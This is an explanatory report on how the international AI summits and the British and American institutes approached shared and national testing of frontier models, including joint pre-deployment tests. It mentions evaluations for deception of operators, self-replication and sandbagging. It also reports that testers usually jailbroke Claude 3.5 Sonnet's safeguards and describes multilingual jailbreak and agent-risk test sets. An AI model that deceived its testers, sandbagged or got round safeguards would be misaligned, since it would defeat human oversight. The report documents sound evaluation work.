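# How the AI Summits Changed Views on Shared and National Testing of AI Models

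## What a government model test is, and what the summits agreed about it

Governments have met at international AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). At the early summits, they discussed who should test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, for dangerous abilities. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models, and people use them almost everywhere. A government outside the developer's home country (where the company has its headquarters) therefore has two broad options. Under shared testing, governments examine a model together, or one examines it and gives the others its results. Under national testing, a government tests models itself, including foreign ones, and relies on its own results. A government that does this often represents a deploying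 country, meaning one where people use the model, whether or not it was built there.

### What testers look for

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the tests planned for the public body that the UK government founded that year. Testers would measure how much a model helps someone who wants to commit cybercrime, spread disinformation on a large scale or acquire a weapon, including through advice on biology and chemistry. They would try to defeat the model's safeguards, sometimes with automated attacks on the whole system and sometimes by examining a single component. They would also look for signs that people could lose control of the model, such as an ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when humans try to intervene. Officials also planned to study bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions, partly after release, when they could draw on usage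 data and incident reports.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025, reports that it has tested more than 30 models. It has also built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication and tried out ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test.

A government model test produces findings, not a pass or fail grade. British officials wrote in the founding paper that the institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, and they conceded that a test may not find the upper limit of what a model can do. A government that receives another's results therefore has to interpret an incomplete set of findings for itself.

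### Why testers need early access

A pre-deployment test takes place before a model's public release, while the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. Most leading models are closed, meaning that they run on the developer's own computers and outsiders can only send them requests through a website or programming interface once the developer opens it. Models intended for public download are also unavailable to outsiders until they are published. A government that wants to test a model before release therefore needs early access, which is the developer's permission to examine it.

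*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits testers face when they can study only the commercial product. The product's guardrails may hide what the underlying model can do, and caps on the number of requests may leave testers with too few runs for a statistically meaningful result. By the time they find a dangerous capability, the public already has access to it.

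Early access also varies in depth and length, so two governments could both have early access to a model and still be unable to run the same test on it. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. A tester with black-box access can send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the tester full access to the internals and the ability to retrain the model. The time allowed ranges from less than a week to more than 20 working days. The UK institute and Apollo, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

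In Britain, developers give this permission voluntarily. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with two American developers as voluntary. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still defending the voluntary system in August 2026, though he declined to rule out legislation. The American testing body relies on agreements with five developers, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that developers give it versions with weaker guardrails.

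### The institutes

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) defines an AI safety institute as a state-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI systems before or alongside their release. Britain announced its institute the week before Bletchley and launched it at the summit. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced that April and funded with an initial £100 million. Within months of its founding, the institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing.

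The United States announced its own institute during the summit week and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Its tasks included evaluating the most advanced models, developing testing standards, and coordinating with similar institutes in allied and partner countries, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025. Japan and Singapore also had institutes by the Seoul summit, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*.

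The UK institute is considerably larger than the US center, although most frontier developers are based in the US. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the UK institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that the US center has substantially fewer resources. Such institutes need the goodwill of the companies they examine, and *Signals in the Noise* repeats a warning that this closeness invites regulatory capture and reduces the appetite for tougher enforcement.

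### Methods, results and access

"Cooperation on testing" can mean that governments share methods, results or access. Methods are the questions, datasets, software and scoring rules that make up a test. Results are findings about a particular model. Sharing access lets officials from one country examine a model whose developer is based in another.

Different people control test methods, results and access to models. A government can share a test it wrote without asking any company, but tests that bear on national security are harder to share because they draw on very sensitive knowledge. British officials gave this as the reason only governments can run them. Sharing results involves the developer more closely, because a report on how to break a safeguard would help an attacker if it leaked and may reveal trade secrets. Evaluators therefore commonly work under non-disclosure agreements. Access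 begins with the developer's consent. A deploying country that has received only methods can run them on the commercial product after release, while one that has received only results has to trust whoever produced them.

### Bletchley: home-country tests with a reservation

Governments agreed to two texts at Bletchley. The one with broader support was the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China, and the European Union as supporters. The declaration contains little about testing. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants said developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing. They resolved to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries"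 and said these policies would need tools for safety testing. They made no plan to share test results with one another.

The text on testing came a day after the declaration, from a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. Ten companies joined them: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The list does not include China, India, Brazil or 15 other countries that had joined the declaration. Nobody signed the document, which is a chair's statement of what participants recognised and planned.

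To see what its wording means, suppose a company in California builds a model that people in South Korea will use.

In the central passage, governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models "developed within their countries". Seeing that a test happens is a weaker commitment than running it, and the United States, as the home country, could meet it by leaving the work to a private evaluator. It would act under its own law and collaborate, "as appropriate", with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", so both politics and skill would affect its choice of partners. The tests should take place before and after deployment and cover national security, public safety and serious harm to society.

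In the text, South Korea is a recipient of test results. Governments "plan" to share the outcomes with countries where the model will be deployed, if they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Only the government holding the results has a role in judging whether those conditions are met.

The arrangement is, however, "without prejudice to the responsibilities and competences of governments" in deploying countries to protect their citizens against critical risks. In legal drafting, "without prejudice to" means that the preceding words do not limit what follows. The South Korean government could therefore wait for the American results, ignore them, or examine the model itself. The passage does not mention tests by deploying countries, but it allows them.

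The participants said they would "work towards shared methodologies" and, "in due course", shared standards, but they did not promise one another access to models. In a separate document, the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain welcomed commitments from companies to let its institute test their models before deployment and to work with other countries' institutes, including the American one.

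The British summary also makes a stronger claim than the statement it summarises. According to the summary, participants agreed that the next generation of models would undergo "state-led testing" before release, but the phrase "state-led" does not appear in the testing statement. Some participants proposed going further by putting voluntary commitments into law, testing models early in training, or making developers prove a model safe before release. The meeting left these proposals to later summits.

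Ministers spoke that day of both national capacity and partnership. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that companies should not "mark their own homework" and gave his own country's institute the leading part, in partnership with others. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, endorsed the principle that governments should develop the ability to test frontier models, and also announced that Singapore would build its tools together with Britain. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, spoke of the two institutes working "in lockstep". Germany was more reserved, saying only that it noted the new institute with interest and looked forward to exploring cooperation. Most of these governments saw a national testing body as a way to cooperate, and few seem to have seen a conflict between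 the two.

### Seoul: more about methods

Six months later the same ten countries and the European Union issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). It acknowledges the Bletchley testing statement, and paragraph 2.4 lists steps that cooperation "may include". One is "the exchange or joint creation of evaluations, data sets and associated criteria, where appropriate". Because "evaluations" is listed with data sets and criteria, it appears to mean the tests themselves, so this step concerns methods. Another step is to share information about models, "including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate". That comes close to sharing results, and it is in one respect broader than Bletchley, because it would cover information from any source. But the Seoul statement drops the special place that Bletchley gave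 to deploying countries, and it replaces "plan to" with "may include". Paragraph 3 adds an ambition to build an international network, which led to the group of government testing bodies that launched in November 2024.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union, again without China, issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In paragraph 1.2 they recognised an increasing role in "promoting credible external evaluations" for frontier models developed in their jurisdictions, where those models could pose severe risks. This extends the home-country principle to more than twice as many governments, but in a softer form. They promote tests, whereas the Bletchley group would see that tests happen, and they do so only for models that could be severely dangerous. In paragraph 1.6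 they planned, through their institutes, to share best practices and evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to collaborate on testing guidelines. They also asked for methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. A safeguard that works in English may not work in Korean or Swahili, so a country where a model is deployed has a reason to do some testing of its own. The statement does not mention the results of tests on particular models.

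The companies' own promises at Seoul give the home country even more prominence. Sixteen firms, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They would consider, as appropriate, results from independent evaluators, their "home governments" and other bodies those governments deem appropriate when assessing risks. They would also share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including home governments. The text does not give other countries where the models are deployed any claim of their own.

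The firms defined a home government by the location of a company's headquarters, whereas the Bletchley group had referred to where a model is developed. Google DeepMind, for example, works largely from London, but its parent, Google, has its headquarters in California. Britain could therefore call itself the home country of a DeepMind model under the Bletchley wording, but Google's home government under the Seoul commitments is the US government.

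### Paris and New Delhi: no testing clause

The declaration from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris has no clause on model testing. Its signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The rest is about access to AI, energy, jobs and similar matters. The European Union, the African Union Commission and 58 countries, including China, signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

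The minister Twycross (2025) wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the British government had agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed it because it found that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported the same explanation at the time, and that Downing Street denied Britain was following Washington. It also quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with.

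The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, by the policy researcher Laura Caroli, cites reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Those reports are second-hand, though they would fit the speech Vice President JD Vance gave in Paris. Neither country's refusal is evidence that it opposed shared testing, because the declaration did not mention testing. If anything, Britain's complaint suggests the opposite, since it wanted the declaration to say more about security.

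A year later both countries, along with China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The copy published by India's embassy in Belgrade lists 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agency. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gave a slightly lower count on the day, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gave a later total of 91. The participants made no commitment to test models or exchange findings. They came closest by recognising a "voluntary and non-binding Trusted AI Commons", a platform of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can use and adapt. In the terms above, this is about the least demanding way of sharing methods, since each country can use what it likes without any obligation to the others. On security, the participants recognised "industry-led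 voluntary measures", and they promised to respect national sovereignty.

| Text | Participants | US, UK, China | Methods | Results | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | 11 | US and UK | Work towards shared methods | Plan to share with deploying countries | No clause |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | 11 | US and UK | May exchange or jointly create tests | May share information about models | No clause |
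| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 28 | US and UK | Plan to share datasets and practices | No clause | No clause |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | 60 | China | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 89 | All three | Voluntary platform with benchmarks | No clause | No clause |

### How much weight the texts can bear

None of these documents is binding. They record what governments were willing to sign together, not whether anyone ran a test or shared a result. If a declaration omits some area of work, that is also only weak evidence that the work stopped. The network of testing bodies kept meeting after New Delhi, with the United States still a member according to the AI Security Institute (2026), although neither of the last two declarations mentions the network. A longer list of signatories does not mean wider agreement on testing either, because the testing clauses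 shrank as the lists grew.

The Bletchley statement is the most useful of them because it shows where governments started. Even with a new institute to celebrate and the leading companies in the room, eleven participants combined home-country testing with a reserved national right. A deploying country that later chose to test American models itself would be using that right. A home country that withheld its results could cite the words "safely, securely and appropriately".

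## The 2025 speeches and the renaming of the British and American institutes

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and three politicians publicly explained the new direction. JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke at the Paris summit on 11 February. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the UK institute at the Munich Security Conference. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Vance did not discuss testing. Kyle and Lutnick both said their institutes would keep testing models, including foreign ones, but only Kyle promised to share results with other countries.

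### Vance in Paris

In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that conferences on new technology tend to be too cautious, and that restricting AI now would stifle a very promising invention and protect the companies that already lead the market. He said governments should therefore ask who would benefit when a large incumbent requests safety regulation. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he was still making this argument in September 2026, when he called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse".

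He was bluntest about foreign regulation. He said the administration was troubled by reports that other governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". His examples were two European Union laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on personal data. Neither concerns testing AI models for dangerous abilities. A law that forced American developers to submit their models to a foreign government for testing might well draw the same objection, though voluntary testing probably would not.

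Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", but near the end of his speech he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He did not list the concerns that remained. The threats he described in most detail came from authoritarian governments, which he accused of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda. He promised to work with allies to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. The policy researcher Miles Brundage called this passage heartening in *Emergency blog post*.

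Vance did not mention model tests or either institute in the speech, so he neither withdrew nor renewed the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. He said America did not want to "go it alone", but he was asking for partners in building and using AI. The choice of delegates is a better clue to the status of testing. According to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), the administration cancelled the trips of Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including people from the US institute, and sent staff from the White House science office. The US institute was then leading the international network of testing bodies.

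### Kyle in Munich

Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the new name would match what most people expected of such an institute. Its scientists would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how AI could undermine human control. He added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), and a collaboration with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute would not study freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias or discrimination. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would deal with those subjects through other programmes.

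In his Munich speech, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and he warned of dangers from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, first published the evening before the speech, had reported, however, that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok".

His main change to testing was to order the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". His reason was that, although American companies had led the way in taking security seriously, Britain needed to examine every model regardless of origin. The institute can study an open model, including a Chinese one, as soon as the developer publishes the files. The order gave it no new power to test closed models, because it still needed the company's permission.

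Kyle also said that Britain could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with its allies. This combines shared and national testing, and it goes beyond Bletchley because the results would come from a deploying country. Kyle attached none of the Bletchley conditions. But he did not name the allies, give a timetable or say how much detail the allies would receive.

The promise was less definite ten days later. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that Britain would share "scientific research" with allies, which could equally mean methods or results. In his letter to the committee the same day, he repeated the testing order without mentioning allies. These differences may just be loose drafting. In any case, outsiders would struggle to check the original promise because it concerned results that Britain would not publish.

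Kyle assured his audience that testing was "not a barrier to market access", meaning that a company could sell a model in Britain whatever the institute found. He did not mention Vance, but the assurance addressed the complaint Vance had made about foreign governments three days earlier. Kyle conceded little, because the institute had left release decisions to companies from the start.

### Lutnick and the US center

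The American institute's new name was apparently undecided until late. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that still included "safety", but the word had been dropped five days later. A draft press release for the earlier plan gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

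In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The duties listed for the renamed center differ less from the institute's earlier work than his remarks suggest. The center would be industry's main contact in government for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

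Most of this came from the previous administration. In October 2024 President Joe Biden had signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the main contact for developers and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified tests. The memorandum named the same three risks as well as "system autonomy", a model's ability to act by itself. It also asked testers to consider privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. Lutnick mentioned none of these, although his phrase "such as" could include autonomy. He also did not say whether the center should test models before their release, which the memorandum had required it to do for at least two models if companies cooperated.

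The new duties mostly concern foreign countries. The center would compare the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, track the spread of foreign AI and assess international competition. It would also look for foreign influence and security flaws in adversaries' models, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to get into a system or change its behaviour. Some of this is testing for danger, but some is closer to market or intelligence analysis, since a model can be a strong competitor without being dangerous.

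Lutnick also told the center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. A testing body was now also responsible for opposing the kind of foreign regulation Vance had complained about in Paris. This complicates shared testing, because an ally that receives the center's findings about an American model has reason to wonder whether the center is also defending that model's place in the ally's market.

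Lutnick did not require the center to share results with other governments. The testing section of Biden's memorandum had not required this of the institute either, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. Under that section, the institute had to report to the president's national security adviser, other agencies and the developers.

### The two mandates side by side

| Subject | UK institute, February 2025 | US center, June 2025 |
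|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Bias and free speech | Excluded | Not among the duties |
| Models | From any country, open or closed | American and "adversary" systems |
| Backdoors in foreign models | Not mentioned | Included |
| Role of developers | Partnerships | Voluntary agreements |
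| Results | Kept from the public, shared with allies | No duty to share abroad |
| Regulation | Testing is no barrier to market access | Resist foreign regulation of American technology |
| International standards | Not mentioned | Seek American "dominance" |
| Government partners | Interior ministry, defence laboratory, cyber agency | Defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |

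The two bodies' lists of risks overlap enough for them to run the same tests on weapons and hacking. It is less certain that both would test models from friendly countries. Kyle's order plainly covers models from Mistral, a French company. Lutnick did not clearly tell the center to test such models, which are neither American nor from an adversary, for dangerous abilities. The center could study how widely people use them, since its duties include studying the adoption of foreign systems.

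The British and American institutes' mandates on regulation are compatible as long as British testing stays voluntary, because Britain can then examine American models without regulating their developers. If Parliament made pre-deployment tests compulsory, the US center might have to oppose a practice its closest partner depends on.

### Supporters, critics and the official reply

Vance's supporters had little to say about testing. On the day of the speech, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, praised his rejection of precautionary regulation in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, arguing that overregulating Western companies would leave the market to autocratic states. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed Lutnick's mandate for its attention to model evaluation and to risks from both domestic and foreign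 models. He asked lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority. He had been more guarded about the British change, saying that "the work needs to go on" whatever the institute was called, as quoted by MacKenzie in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a practical case for focusing narrowly on security risks from the most advanced models. He was dismayed by the summit, but thought this work had a better chance of American support because it did not need regulation across society. He also wrote that British and American collaborations on testing were continuing, which is some evidence that the speech had not ended them.

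The British government insisted that little had changed. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Critics pointed to the same press release, which said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" by this, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The article also noted that Rishi Sunak, as prime minister, had wanted the institute to study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

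Kyle's assurance was accurate for weapons, hacking and loss of control, which were in the institute's plans from 2023, but not for social harms. Those were also in the plans, and Meyer noted that the institute had even invited grant applications on them.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, welcomed signs that the British institute might study the risks of using frontier models in defence, but warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear systems too early (Khlaaf, 2025). She also wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. The press release announced one such partnership, an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services, which meant Britain was becoming a partner of a company whose models its institute tests.

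*Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) argued that the new name marked a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at Harvard, and his two co-authors accepted that security risks are easier to measure, but thought that focusing on them could be too narrow. They connected the change with OpenAI's March proposal for a single "front door" to the government. That connection is weak, because Biden's memorandum had already made the institute the main point of contact. Their objection to the narrower list of risks is better founded, as the comparison with the memorandum shows.

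### Did Paris cause the shift?

The US policy that Vance presented in Paris already existed when he spoke. On his first day in office, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The administration had also dropped the institute's staff from the Paris delegation before the speech. Even the R Street Institute, which admired the speech, described it as the end of a month-long change of course. The change of administration explains why Lutnick left out discrimination and civil rights and told the center to resist foreign regulation, but not the focus on national security tests, which Biden had ordered.

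The evidence that Vance's Paris speech caused the renaming is stronger for Britain, where the change came three days later. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described it as an effort to align with Washington, and Meyer thought Britain was falling into "lockstep" with Trump. But journalists had the press release by 13 February, two days after the speech, and officials are unlikely to have negotiated the Anthropic agreement and planned a joint team with the Home Office in that time. They could have chosen only the name or the date after the speech. They could also have been adjusting to the new American government for weeks, in which case Trump's return caused the change and the speech at most affected its timing. The public statements do not record when ministers made the decision, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

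Another possible explanation is the release of R1, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It came out on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, so dates alone cannot separate the two causes. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17 percent in one day, and Trump spoke of a "wake-up call". A strong, cheap Chinese model would give both governments a reason to test foreign systems. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the threat from DeepSeek, Vallance (2025), in *National Security*, replied for the government that the institute tests advanced systems "wherever they come from", the same words Kyle had used in Munich.

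This explanation also has weaknesses. In Munich, Kyle mentioned DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly technology can advance, not as a threat. Two weeks earlier his junior minister, Feryal Clark, had called downloading it a "personal choice", according to Claims Journal's *UK Warns DeepSeek Users of Data Risks But Won’t Ban It Yet* (2025). A Chinese model also cannot explain why Britain excluded bias or why Lutnick wanted to resist regulation by foreign governments in general. DeepSeek probably helps to explain the clauses on foreign models, while the change of administration accounts for more of the rest. The Paris summit may have affected the timing and tone of the British announcement.

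### From mandate to practice

Lutnick's list of duties for the center did not include a budget. In 2025, when Trump was proposing to cut funding for the center's parent agency, Axios suggested that this funding would be a better guide to the administration's priorities than the center's name. A mandate is also not evidence that testers received early access or that any ally saw their findings.

Political language was also a poor guide to later policy. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was pushing for evaluations again, now for national security. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called this a "180". The change was smaller for the center, because Lutnick had assigned it such evaluations eleven months earlier.

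By November 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed a White House campaign to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). A change in supervision may have mattered more. Officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The center also had no leader, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026), and critics feared that it might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. A foreign government would have to consider that possibility before relying on the center's results.

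## Tests that governments ran together

Governments published the results of five joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. In two, Britain and the United States examined American models before release. The Network, the group of government testing bodies that grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, ran the other three, mainly to compare methods.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In autumn 2024, Anthropic gave the British and American institutes early access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI did the same with o1. The institutes shared their findings with each company before it released its model, and they published their reports within a month of the release.

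The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) each ran their own tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though both called the work joint testing. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests as "separate but complementary". In the longer technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) added that they had worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

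The American and British teams tested Claude's hacking skills with different sets of challenges. The American team used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges taken from hacking competitions. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed. Private challenges are less likely to have been in a model's training data, but outsiders cannot check the results. In the American test, Claude solved 32.5 percent of the challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model (35 percent). In the British test, it solved 36 percent of the tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, more than the best comparison model (29 percent). The results are compatible, because the questions differed and the institutes warned that small differences may fall within the margin of error. But a third government that saw only one set of results would have formed a slightly different impression of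 the model depending on which set it saw.

The American and British teams both usually succeeded in getting around Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed for that purpose. The Americans tried public jailbreaks, and the British also tried private ones. Because the teams attacked the model separately, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

Only the American institute published findings on biology. It found that Claude mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice research questions, but sometimes did better than them when it could use specialist software. The British institute withheld its biology findings on both models from publication. It may still have shown them to the Americans, so this isn't evidence of a limit on sharing between allies.

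The tests of o1 followed the same pattern but did not cover safeguards. The institutes received a version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that experts from the National Security Agency and other federal bodies helped the American team. That team found that o1 solved 45 percent of the Cybench challenges, against 35 percent for the best comparison model, and that it solved three cryptography challenges that no other tested model solved.

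These tests gave Britain more than the Bletchley statement had offered countries that deploy AI models, because British officials examined the models themselves instead of waiting for American results. Each government ran its own tests as part of the joint effort, so neither had to rely on the other's work.

### The Network's first exercise

The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not joined the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy had joined it but were not members of the Network. The American institute was the first chair. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, the members' priorities included best practices for testing and common approaches to interpreting the results.

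Shortly before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta had already released, so this was not a pre-deployment test. They wanted to learn how to run a test together and were not looking for dangerous abilities. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they used school mathematics problems, reading questions (some of them unanswerable) and a test in fourteen languages. The members acknowledged that the mathematics and reading questions were probably too easy to distinguish between good models.

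On the mathematics problems, the Singaporean team first measured 89.9 percent correct answers, the British team 94.8 and the American team 96.4. The teams exchanged code and logs, and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's final answer and how much text they allowed it to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

On the reading test, the model scored 73.3 in Britain's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The scores differed mostly because the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the instructions it was given.

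A government that received only Singapore's first mathematics score would have underestimated the model and could not have found the problem. Officials may therefore need another government's code, settings and logs to rely on its results. These are harder to share when the test concerns weapons.

### The second exercise: ten languages

The Network published its second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, on 10 February 2025. Its main aims were to develop a common method for testing safeguards in different languages and to learn how well an AI model could grade the answers compared with human reviewers. The scores were secondary. The members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, both already available to download.

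Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in every language, another AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers from the participating institutes checked the grades.

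Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that people judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. They were worst for jailbreaks, with at least one model giving acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. But on privacy, results were worse in English than in the other languages.

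The automated grader was also unreliable. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones, often because it accepted answers that began with a warning but then helped the user. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated grader accepted this answer, but the human reviewer rejected it.

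Human reviewers solve only part of the problem, because laws and customs differ from place to place. Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It found that some prompts no longer tested malicious use from that standpoint. Even governments that trust one another completely therefore have a practical reason to do some national testing.

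In a smaller part of the exercise, Britain ran Cybench and a French set of hacking tests on Mistral Large, and Japan and Korea supplied translations in their own languages. This time the members had agreed on the wording of the instructions in advance, so they had much less work reconciling the results afterwards.

Vij and colleagues did not reveal which model got which score, so outsiders could not use the published figures to choose between Mistral Large and Gemma 2, though they could learn about the method from them.

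### The third exercise: agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are systems in which a model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. The Network published it on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that this part had about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools across nine languages. Some tasks were direct requests for the agent to do something harmful, and others were harmless requests with a hidden risk. For example, an agent asked to post messages from a file might have to notice that one of them contained a password.

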